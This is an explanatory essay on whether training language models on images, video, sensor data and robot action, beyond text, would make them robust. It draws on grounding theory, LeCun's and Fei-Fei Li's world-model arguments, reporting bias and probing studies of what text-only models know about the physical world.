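# Would training on direct observation and embodiment make language models robust?

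## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text, mostly from existing text such as books, web pages, computer code and transcripts. Nearly all of this text is people's reports about the world. Some researchers think that learning from these reports makes the models fail in ways that are hard to predict, and that training on images, video, sensor readings or a robot's own actions would make them reliable.

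A question that spread on social media in February 2026 is an example of the failures they have in mind. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, since the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the first post showed replies from four chat assistants, all of which recommended walking. A company later put the question to 53 models several times each, and only five consistently answered correctly.

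Yet a model that fails this question can get it right when given different instructions. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, a 100-metre version of the question twenty times under each of six prompting conditions. It scored 0% on the question alone, 85% when instructed to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, and 100% with all the additions combined. The experiment was small and tested only one model, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

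The argument for training on direct observation and embodiment starts with what people leave out when they write. For example, hardly anyone writes that the car has to be brought to the car wash. Every clip of a car wash would show this, and the argument is that a model trained on such footage would not be misled by a short distance or an unusual phrasing.

First-order data are records of the world itself, such as photographs, video, sensor readings and the results of one's own actions, as opposed to people's descriptions of it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating text as testimony that a model inherits from the people who observed and measured. On that view, a text-only system should do well on settled matters that many texts cover, and badly on facts that are recent, obscure, perceptual or dependent on a measurement. The file format doesn't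 matter, so a weather station's log is first-order data even if it is stored as digits in a text file. Photographs from the web are a slightly awkward case, since a person chose the subject and the moment, and often wrote the caption that is used with the picture in training.

### How text and images enter a model

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

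loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Over trillions of tokens, training favours anything that helps to predict the next one, including grammar, facts and steps of reasoning. It equally favours spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict well in the training data but do not reflect a cause and can fail elsewhere. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true. Developers then train the model further on sample answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable results, so a finished chat assistant is no longer a pure predictor of web text.

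A vision-language model takes images or video as input as well as text. In a common design, an encoder, itself a neural network, cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what is there. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels in 14-pixel squares gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. A projection, often only one or two network layers, converts these vectors to the format of the language model's own token vectors, and the language model then processes them as though they were tokens in the prompt. Joint training on pictures paired with text adjusts the projection, usually the language model and sometimes the encoder. Other developers train a single network on mixed text and images from the start. Both are forms of multimodal training, the training of one model on text together with images, video, sound or other signals. In the common design, the loss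 still counts only text tokens, so the model learns to use the picture to predict the text paired with it, and visual detail on which no caption or question depends has little effect on what the model learns.

### Four things the cure may mean

Proposals to train on "the world" use quite different kinds of data. Still images show what things look like and where they are, but not what happens next. Video adds time and motion, but the model has no influence on what it sees. Recordings of a robot's actions add commands, so each record includes what the motors did and what the camera captured before and after. A human operator or an earlier controller usually chose those commands. In trial and error, the model chooses the action itself and the outcome goes back into training, so the data include the consequences of its own mistakes. The model is then making interventions, which means it sets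 a variable by acting instead of observing whatever value the variable happens to take. This offers some protection against confounders, which are factors that influence two others and so make them vary together.

A disappointing result with photographs therefore leaves trial and error untested. Generalizing from robot results is risky too, because today's robot systems are seldom trained without text. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) argues for machines that acquire their own world models, which are internal models that predict how a situation will develop, often given an action. It concedes that linguistic data play the dominant role in training most current systems, and that several vision-language-action models start from a pretrained language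 model because text is so plentiful. Robot data are scarce and expensive to collect. An experiment with such a system tests what action adds to text, but cannot show what action would do instead of text.

### Grounding and embodiment

Grounding means tying words or internal symbols to things outside the text, through perception, action or other feedback. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, which explains unknown characters only with other unknown characters. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it with difficulty, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world. Harnad thought it was impossible for a learner with no first language, and he believed that any purely symbolic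 model of the mind was in the same position.

Harnad's solution starts with two kinds of representation derived from the senses. Iconic representations are analog copies of sensory input, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina, and they let a learner judge whether two inputs are alike. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably distinguish, for example, horses from anything they might be confused with, which makes naming possible. Grounded names can then combine into statements of the form "an X is a Y that is Z", so a learner who knows horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the sentence "a zebra is a horse that is striped". So even on Harnad's account, a learner can acquire a great deal through language, provided that some words are grounded in the senses.

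Harnad criticized the symbolic AI of his day and asked how symbols could have meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning people give them when reading them. This is a separate question from how often a system makes mistakes. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, therefore measure accuracy, robustness and the handling of new combinations separately. In their toy grid world, an agent interprets each single symbol accurately but fails on a combination they had withheld.

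Embodiment is a narrower notion than grounding. It means having a physical or simulated body whose actions change what the system observes next. A fixed camera can supply grounding without embodiment. *Embodied Language Learning* (Amin and Rayz, 2024) argues that learning some properties, such as weight and hardness, requires a body. Lifting an opaque container, for example, is a way to find out that it is empty. Whether human understanding depends on the body is unsettled. Trott describes two hypotheses in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*. The weak one is that people to some extent re-enact seeing and moving when they process language, possibly only as a by-product. The strong one is that they could not understand language without doing so. Trott finds good evidence for the weak hypothesis and spottier evidence for the strong one, but only the strong one would count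 against a model without a body.

### Four measures of robustness

Robustness is a model's ability to keep performing well when someone rewords the input, when conditions change, or when an input is unusual or chosen to cause an error. Researchers measure it in several ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A test of **accuracy under distribution shift** compares the model's score on familiar data, such as street photographs taken by day, with its score on data that differ in a known way, such as street photographs taken at night. A drop in score is often due to the model's reliance on spurious correlations.

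A model is **consistent across rewordings** if its answer stays the same when a question is reworded or simply repeated. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied a strict version of this test to 18 recent models, using 136 families of four closely related easy questions and running each question six times. A model's consistency on a question is the chance that four answers drawn at random from its six are all right. If c of the six are right, that chance is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. A model that answers correctly five times in six thus has an accuracy of 83% and a consistency of 5/15, or 33%. A family's score is the product of its four consistencies. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, reached 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families; Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 91.2% and 63.0%. In one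 family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. Kelly and colleagues kept questions that earlier models had got wrong, so everyday failure rates should be lower, and their variants change details of a question as well as its phrasing.

The evidence on pure rewording is mixed. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four pathology systems, yet 8 to 23% of the answers changed, so gains and losses must have roughly cancelled out. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable shift in how often four models made one kind of choice across 262 reworded prompts. This is somewhat reassuring, but an overall rate can stay the same even when individual answers change.

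**Calibration and factual error.** Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The rate of false statements has to be measured separately, because a well-calibrated model can still be wrong often if its confidence is often low. Hedging alone is weak evidence of calibration. Kelly and colleagues found expressions of doubt, or alternative answers, in 39% of the failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They did not label the correct answers in the same way, so we don't know whether the models hedge more when they are wrong.

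**Resistance to worst-case inputs.** An attacker may change the input within some limit, such as by altering every pixel slightly or adding a sentence to the prompt. The model passes only if no permitted change produces an error. A model that answers correctly on 999 of 1,000 permitted rewordings therefore fails this test, despite its high average accuracy.

### What has to be true for the cure to work

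The claim is true only if observation provides something that text lacks, training transfers it to the system that answers questions, and having it removes the causes of failure.

The easiest part of the claim to believe is that observation carries information that descriptions lack. The survey *World Models* (2026) points out that descriptions lose fine spatial relations, continuous motion and exact measurements. Transfer to the language model is less certain, because an encoder may capture a detail that has no effect when the model answers a question in text.

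The claim assumes that a model with the right information will answer reliably, and the car wash question gives reason to doubt this. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests of that type, each with an impossible premise hidden among numbers that prompt calculation. Wu and colleagues selected the requests to expose failures, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. For cases in which a model had mentioned the obstacle that made the request impossible but complied anyway, they then asked about the obstacle separately from the task. The answers often showed the right common sense. They conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the framing of the task suppresses it. This is convincing for the cases they probed, but in those cases the model had already mentioned the obstacle. In 31% of Claude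 Opus 4.7's answers, and around 60% for several other models, the obstacle was never mentioned, and missing knowledge is still a possible explanation for those failures.

Another failure, the reversal curse, fits the missing-data diagnosis even less well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models that can name a celebrity's parent often cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. The training text supplied the one fact needed to answer both questions, so it is hard to see what a photograph of the family would add.

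A model can also gain ability without gaining robustness. Li and colleagues tested for this with pairs of questions in which one small edit removes the obstacle, such as changing a couch to a lamp. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the more laborious option every time the obstacle was present. When the obstacle was absent, it still chose that option 18% of the time, compared with 10% for human raters. It ranked first of ten models on the questions with an obstacle and fourth on the pairs. A higher score after training on video could likewise come from a new habit that happens to suit the test.

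Leading models are already multimodal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could take images as input, yet it failed the bare car-wash question all twenty times. All 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested take images, and 73% of their wrong answers came from misperceiving pictures, mainly misjudging positions and miscounting objects. The nine best models scored 83 to 97% on families of text questions and 64 to 89% on families with images. We can't tell from these figures whether training on pictures helped with text, because there are no versions of the same models trained without pictures to compare. The figures do rule out the simplest form of the claim, that some exposure to images is enough. We still don't know how much models that have already had a good deal of sensory training would gain from more of it, or from another kind of training such as video or trial and error.

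## Why observation might supply what text leaves out

The best-known argument that text is not enough is the octopus story in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

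The octopus manages small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how B's attempt to build one went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and couldn't build a catapult, but it can avoid suspicion by replying with a few words of praise. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't send anything useful. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about things outside language. They conclude that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

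The bear example no longer predicts how language models behave. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas language models train on trillions of words, including plenty about bears and sticks, and current chat assistants answer A's question sensibly. The argument is stronger for situations unlike anything people have written about. Bender and Koller also concede that text can sometimes provide partial grounding. Public Java code includes unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input, and a learner able to recognize these tests could conceivably learn from them what the code means. So a text file can supply some grounding if it records what happened when something ran.

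In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Yonatan Bisk, Ari Holtzman and colleagues respond to the limits of text with a research programme based on five "world scopes", each of which adds to the one before: a curated corpus, the text of the internet, perception, embodiment, and social interaction. They ask, for example, whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A model trained on internet text may learn that oranges and baseballs both roll. Perception adds how the surfaces look and how easily each object deforms, though a model watching footage could misjudge the force needed, because people treat baseballs much more roughly than oranges. Someone who has handled all three knows that an orange fits the hand like a baseball but has a peel and squashes like a banana. The example is persuasive about how each scope could enrich a model's answers, but Bisk and colleagues did not measure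 whether a wider scope leads to fewer unpredictable mistakes.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl had argued that no amount of passive observation alone could answer questions about what an action would cause or what would have happened otherwise. ChatGPT made him reconsider. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had overlooked the causal information in the text, which a program can cite without access to the underlying data. On this view, a language model summarizes causal models that people have already worked out and written down. Pearl compared this to learning from teachers who cannot experiment and who themselves learned from books.

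This is usually taken as a criticism of language models, and Pearl partly meant it that way. He said that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would not apply a solution to a new problem with the same structure, though the system he was judging is now three years old. But his example also counts against raw observation. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner would have survived a firing squad if one of two riflemen had not fired, and with some prompting it correctly explained that the other rifleman's shot would have killed him. Pearl said that a system trained on data from actual firing squads could not even have understood the question.

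### LeCun, Li and their companies

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is the most prominent advocate of learning from the world. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to co-found AMI Labs in Paris, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In its mission statement, quoted in *Who’s behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ startup*, the company promises applications "where reliability, controllability, and safety really matter" and says that real intelligence starts in the world instead of in language.

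LeCun connects observation to reliability through planning. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he argued that an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions before it takes them. He called this the only route to a reliable agent and said that language models are "completely incapable" of it. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks the reasoning consists mainly of manipulating symbols. "Completely" is hard to defend, because Wu and colleagues found that models often show the right common sense when asked about an obstacle separately. A more plausible claim is that language models often fail to make such predictions when they are needed.

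His remedy also goes further than adding video to a chatbot's training. LeCun told Gamble that he spent about ten years failing because he was training systems to predict video at the pixel level. If someone lets go of a pen balanced upright on their hand, it will fall, but nobody can predict the direction, let alone every pixel of the next frame. The design he now favours, the joint embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, converts a scene into an abstract representation and predicts the next representation, so it can ignore details nobody could predict. The inputs would include images, video, audio and scientific data, as Brown University (2026) reported from a talk he gave there, and language would serve as an interface. In October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero argued in a study that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660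 times its size, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…*. If AMI succeeds, it will be hard to tell how much of its success comes from the data and how much from the architecture.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, co-founded World Labs, which builds models that generate and reason about three-dimensional scenes. "The world is not made of words," she wrote in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (Li, 2026). She argues that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn that of space and time, such as how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured. She had earlier given historical examples of reasoning that text alone cannot capture. In one, as summarized by The Decoder, Watson and Crick worked on DNA by handling metal and wire models until the geometry fitted.

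Li separates renderers, which produce pixels for people to look at, from simulators, which represent the objects, positions and forces that make up the state of the world. A renderer can make a city that looks flawless from a drone but fails when someone tries to drive through it. She also wrote in November 2025 that leading models with image input rarely did better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, in a passage quoted in UVA School of Data Science's *Spatial Intelligence*. The best recent models do well on many of the image questions that Kelly and colleagues set, though misperceived pictures still caused most of the wrong answers. Li takes the weakness in spatial estimates as a reason to build models around space from the start, but it is also a warning that a model can train on an enormous number of pictures without learning what they contain.

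### Counting the bytes

LeCun's favourite piece of evidence is a calculation comparing a language model with a four-year-old. The version in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from the end of November 2026, starts from 16,000 waking hours, or about 11 hours a day for four years. Gamble's interview gives the basis for the rate of vision: each optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second, so two eyes deliver 2 megabytes per second. For the model, LeCun assumes 20 to 30 trillion training tokens of 3 bytes each. Taking the higher figure:

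Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Model: 30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Both come to about 100 terabytes. "We’re never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text," LeCun told Gamble after going through the numbers.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In a widely shared post in March 2024, LeCun put each fibre at 10 bytes per second and the training text at 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times as much data as the largest models. The child's advantage has since shrunk to between 1.3 and 1.9 times, partly because training sets have grown and partly because he now assumes 1 byte per second for each fibre. The Decoder's report on a debate in late 2025 still used the old rate, giving 20 megabytes per second alongside a total of 10¹⁴ bytes, which requires only 2 megabytes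 per second.

A near tie is also an odd basis for LeCun's conclusion. If a child and a language model have taken in the same number of bytes and the child understands objects better, the difference must come from what the bytes contain or how the learner uses them. The count does undercut the idea that a language model must know more about the world because it has trained on vastly more data than a child, but that is a much weaker point than the one LeCun draws from it.

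Bytes are a poor measure of information because much of what the eye sends nearly repeats what it sent a moment before. Text is also redundant, but its redundancy is easier to measure. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the loss on their training text could not fall below about 1.69 nats, or 2.4 bits, per token, however large the model. That is a tenth of the 24 bits in LeCun's 3 bytes, so 30 trillion tokens would hold about 9 terabytes of information. The estimate for vision depends on what one counts. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people act on only about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. At that rate, 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes. A child surely learns more than that, since a brain can absorb things that don't affect any decision at the time. But 72 megabytes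 is 1.6 million times smaller than LeCun's figure for vision, and nobody knows where between the two the right number lies.

LeCun's reply, in the 2024 post, is that a system needs redundancy to learn structure from unlabelled data. He is right that pure noise, which has no redundancy, contains no structure to learn. But four years of looking at a blank wall would produce as many bytes as four years of ordinary vision, so byte count still does not measure how much there is to learn.

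Blind children are another difficulty, because they learn to speak and reason without any of the 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun answers in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that they get the data through touch. This is a reasonable defence of sensory experience in general, but it doesn't support the 10¹⁴ figure, which he derived from the optic nerve.

Text is also more selective than video, because people write down what they think is worth saying. A short sentence can condense an enormous amount of observation, so a byte of a textbook is hardly comparable to a byte from the optic nerve. For example, "Smoking causes lung cancer" summarizes decades of medical records, and a model could watch videos of smokers for a very long time without discovering it.

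*Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the world's stock of video is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion text tokens, 2.6 times the indexed web. The conversion is rough because it depends on how many words a second of video is worth, which is itself in dispute. On this estimate, video would add a great deal to the supply of training data, but text would not be negligible. The estimate also implies that the indexed web contains around 500 trillion tokens, far more than the 20 to 30 trillion that LeCun describes as nearly all public text, although much of the web is duplicated or of poor quality.

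LeCun agrees that learning from video is not held back by a shortage of video. YouTube reported for years that its users uploaded 500 hours of video a minute. At that rate, they upload 16,000 hours, about as much as a four-year-old has seen, in about half an hour.

### What writers leave out

A better argument for observation is reporting bias, the tendency of text to omit what everyone already knows. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme showed that the word "murdered" was more common than "inhaled" or "blinked" in the web text they examined. A program that treated word frequency as event frequency would wrongly estimate that murder is more common than inhaling or blinking.

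Suppose that 95% of sheep are white and 5% are black, and that writers mention the colour of one white sheep in a hundred but of every second black one. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general. The share of black sheep among the sheep whose colour appears in the text is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%.

More text of the same kind would make the estimate of 72% more precise without correcting it. To correct it, a learner needs to know how often writers mention each colour, or have a different kind of evidence. That evidence may itself be text, such as a children's book that says sheep are usually white.

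Cory Paik, Stéphane Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues measured this effect in *The World of an Octopus* (2021). They collected people's judgments of how often 521 common objects have each of 11 colours, and compared these with the colours writers give the same objects and with language models' predictions. The predictions were closer to the skewed distribution in the text than to people's judgments, but models trained on images as well as text were less affected. This is direct evidence that pictures can supply some of what writers leave out, although the language models were small by current standards and colour is an unusually favourable case for vision. Photographs have their own reporting bias, since people photograph weddings more often than their commutes, but a continuously running camera would avoid most of it.

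Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and educator, argues that the quantity of text a language model reads partly makes up for its lack of direct experience. His *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models* estimates that a child hears around 10 million words a year, or 100 million by the age of ten. Someone who read day and night at 250 words a minute would get through about 130 million a year. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on some 500 billion words, which would take that reader 3,800 years. Ng argues that with so much text, a model that has never seen a sunrise can still describe one persuasively, and that the path evolution or children follow may not be the most efficient one for an engineered system. He accepts that text alone gives an impoverished view of the world.

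Ng's reply works well for anything that somebody has written down. With billions of writers, that includes many obvious facts, because parents explain them to children and novelists describe them. The reply works less well for facts that nearly everyone leaves out or that are hard to put into words, such as how far a full cup can tilt before it spills. His own figures may also weaken it. GPT-3 needed 5,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard, perhaps because the child gets much of the same information from seeing and handling things. But the human brain may instead learn more from each example, and we can't tell from the word counts which explanation is right.

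These arguments show that observation contains facts that text omits or distorts, and the colour experiment shows that a model can learn some of them from pictures. None of the arguments measures robustness, so they do not show that observation would improve it. If language models are unreliable because they lack observations, they should fail most often on questions about things people seldom write down, and models with visual training should fail less on those questions than otherwise identical models without it. The first step in testing this is to find out how much a model can already learn about the physical world from text.

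## What models learn about the physical world from text alone

Researchers can find out what a model has learned about the physical world from text by asking it questions or by examining its internal states. They usually do the latter by training a probe, a simple predictor, on those states to see what information they contain.

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. To probe for latitude, researchers record the activations for thousands of place names, fit the probe to most of them and check its predictions for the rest. Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results:

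predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might compute the answer itself from partial information. If a simple probe succeeds, the model contains the information in a form that is easy to extract, but may not use it when answering a question.

### Colours and maps inside text-only models

Colour was an early test case. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) studied the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which are small by current standards. It compared their vectors for the 18 most common English colour words with a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. If text conveys how colours are related, words with similar vectors should name colours that look similar.

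BERT's best layer matched the colour space modestly, with a rank correlation of 0.26. Their rankings of which of two pairs of colours was more alike matched roughly 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. A linear probe that predicted the colours from the vectors did better. Abdou and colleagues scored the probe by the share of variation it explained, minus the share it explained when they shuffled the colours. ELECTRA reached 0.78, while fastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it appears near, reached 0.72. Much of what text conveys about colour can therefore be learned from which words occur together.

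In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta, represents where places are in the world. They ran 39,585 place names through the models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probe reached an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes for the death years of historical figures reached 0.84. R² was only 0.36 for places within New York City, which Gurnee and Tegmark had expected because most of those places are obscure. They concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

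Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the test on the same places with much simpler representations. Averages of fixed word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which don't confuse places that share a name, reached 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for the smallest Llama-2 model. The clues in such vectors can be quite indirect. For example, the names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising".

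A probe can also get a high R² without locating places within countries, since predicting the country's average location for every place in it scores at least 0.96. Within countries, the Llama-2 probe's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the training data, the probe's predictions for that continent were worse than using the continent's average location, with every representation.

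This is a good objection to the claim that the model contains a map that would support new questions about unfamiliar places. But text does contain geographic information, since even crude word statistics recover a lot of it. Llama-2 captures more of this information than the fixed Wikipedia vectors do. Half of its predictions fell within 758 km of the right place, compared with 2,448 km for the vectors.

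### Where models and people rate words differently

The most detailed comparison of what text does and doesn't convey is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers had four models rate about 4,400 English words on 18 scales that human volunteers had already used. Seven scales measure non-sensory qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is. Six measure how much people experience what the word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and five measure how much they experience it through actions of the hands and arms, feet and legs, mouth and throat, torso, or the rest of the head. The models responded that they had no body, so the researchers asked how people experience each word.

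People disagree about such ratings, so the fair standard for a model is how well one person's ratings match another's. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, there was no evidence that the model matched people less well than people match each other. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales, all six of them for GPT-4.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether models and people agree about which words are alike when they consider several scales together. "Pasta" and "roses" both have a strong smell, for instance, but pasta is more like noodles overall. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, but 0.21 lower on the motor scales. For Google's PaLM and Gemini, it was 0.21 to 0.24 lower on both the sensory and motor scales. The motor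 gap is therefore the more consistent finding, while the size of the sensory gap seems to depend on the model.

It is unclear why motor features are hardest. Writers may seldom mention which muscles an activity involves, which would be a case of reporting bias, or such knowledge may require a body. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. They also test how well a model knows human experience, which is not quite the same as knowing what will happen when someone drops a glass.

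GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, unlike the older GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text alone. The newer models matched people better, and they improved more on scales more closely related to vision. The strength of that relation accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models and 26% between the two Google models. This suggests that training on images helped, but GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images.

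Two of their other results suggest that better training on text may explain much of the improvement. On taste, the gap between model and people shrank from 2.79 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 for GPT-4, and it is hard to see how photographs would teach a model what things taste of. DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4.

### What people blind from birth know about appearance

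People blind from birth seem to offer a natural comparison with language models, because they must have learned about colour through language. They learn a good deal. Many can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* recounts that their judgments of how similar visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning are almost indistinguishable from sighted people's. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age share the common intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

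Blind and sighted people's concepts differ in the details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment on the sizes of animals. Blind and sighted people alike ranked elephants and rhinos above cows and bears, but the blind participants, unlike the sighted ones, did not rank bears above cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people agreed less about which birds are alike than about which mammals or places are. These results would be expected if conversation conveys broad categories but leaves out distinctions that sighted people see at a glance.

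In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, LNU, Pernell and colleagues (2024) asked blind adults, sighted adults, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how likely someone would be to see or hear various things, such as seeing an object across the street at a glance. The blind and sighted groups gave very similar answers. The models' answers correlated highly with those of both groups, but the models underestimated what people can perceive.

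But blind people are an imperfect comparison for a language model because they still have touch, as LeCun points out, and they also hear and move. Someone who has never seen a bear may have stroked a dog, and knows from their own body what "bigger" means, so they can build on that experience when a friend says that a bear is much bigger than a dog. A text-only model has no such experience. Colour comes closest to a fair test because only sight detects it, but blind people still know from sound and touch how a quality can vary by degrees. So the research shows that language can convey a lot about appearance to someone who has other senses, but it can't show that language would be enough for a system with no senses.

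### Which kinds of text prepare a model for images

If text teaches a model about the visible world, a model trained on the right text should do better when it is later trained on images. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, with more than 100 controlled experiments. In the basic set-up, they trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of text. They then connected it to an image encoder, trained the projection between the two on a million captioned images, and trained the combined system on 3.5 million instructions, only some of which included pictures. They tested the result on 16 sets of questions about images. They varied the text and kept the visual training the same, so differences in the scores should come from the text.

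The researchers first trained 16 models, each on a single source such as code, law, literature or food. The models that did best on tests of spatial understanding, counting and visual puzzles were trained on text rich in reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or in visual description, such as writing about art and food. When the researchers varied the mixture, adding reasoning text improved results until it made up about 75% of the total. A small amount of visual description also helped, but adding more did not. With reasoning text at 60%, the average score was 31.9% when visual text made up 5% of the mixture, 32.7% at 15% and 31.6% at 30%.

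More description probably stops helping a model to see because description mainly teaches it which words go with which things. Once the model has that vocabulary, the encoder can supply what is in a particular picture, and the model still has to work out the answer, which is where practice with code and mathematics helps. It fits this explanation that the benefit of reasoning text appeared with all three image encoders that Han and colleagues tried, whereas performance on perception, such as reading text in an image, depended more on the encoder and the visual training. Another reason is that the total amount of text was fixed, so extra description replaced other text.

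The effects are small, and since the researchers used one fixed random seed, differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. A larger test supports the general direction. It compared two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The one trained on more reasoning text averaged 38.6% on the image questions, and the other averaged 37.3%.

Some of this success may come from guessing based on the wording of the questions rather than from seeing the images. When Han and colleagues added an early round of training on the image questions with the pictures removed, the better model's final score rose to 39.6%. A model can evidently earn some points by guessing, and reasoning text may make it better at that too. Larger models also guess. When asked what was visible in an image that nobody had attached, several leading models of 2025 picked an answer, and Claude Opus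 4.1 described an urban street with buildings and trees.

### What text supplies well and badly

Early benchmarks seemed to show sharp limits on what a model can learn from text. *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced VEC, which tests visual concepts such as shape and material and embodied ones such as temperature and mass. OPT-175B, a text-only model from 2022, scored 85% on material, close to human performance, but did no better than guessing on mass. Models trained with images reached human level on the embodied concepts. Training language models to imitate the image-trained ones improved them about as much as making them 134 times larger. This suggests that images were an efficient source of this knowledge, but also that larger text-only models could acquire some of it.

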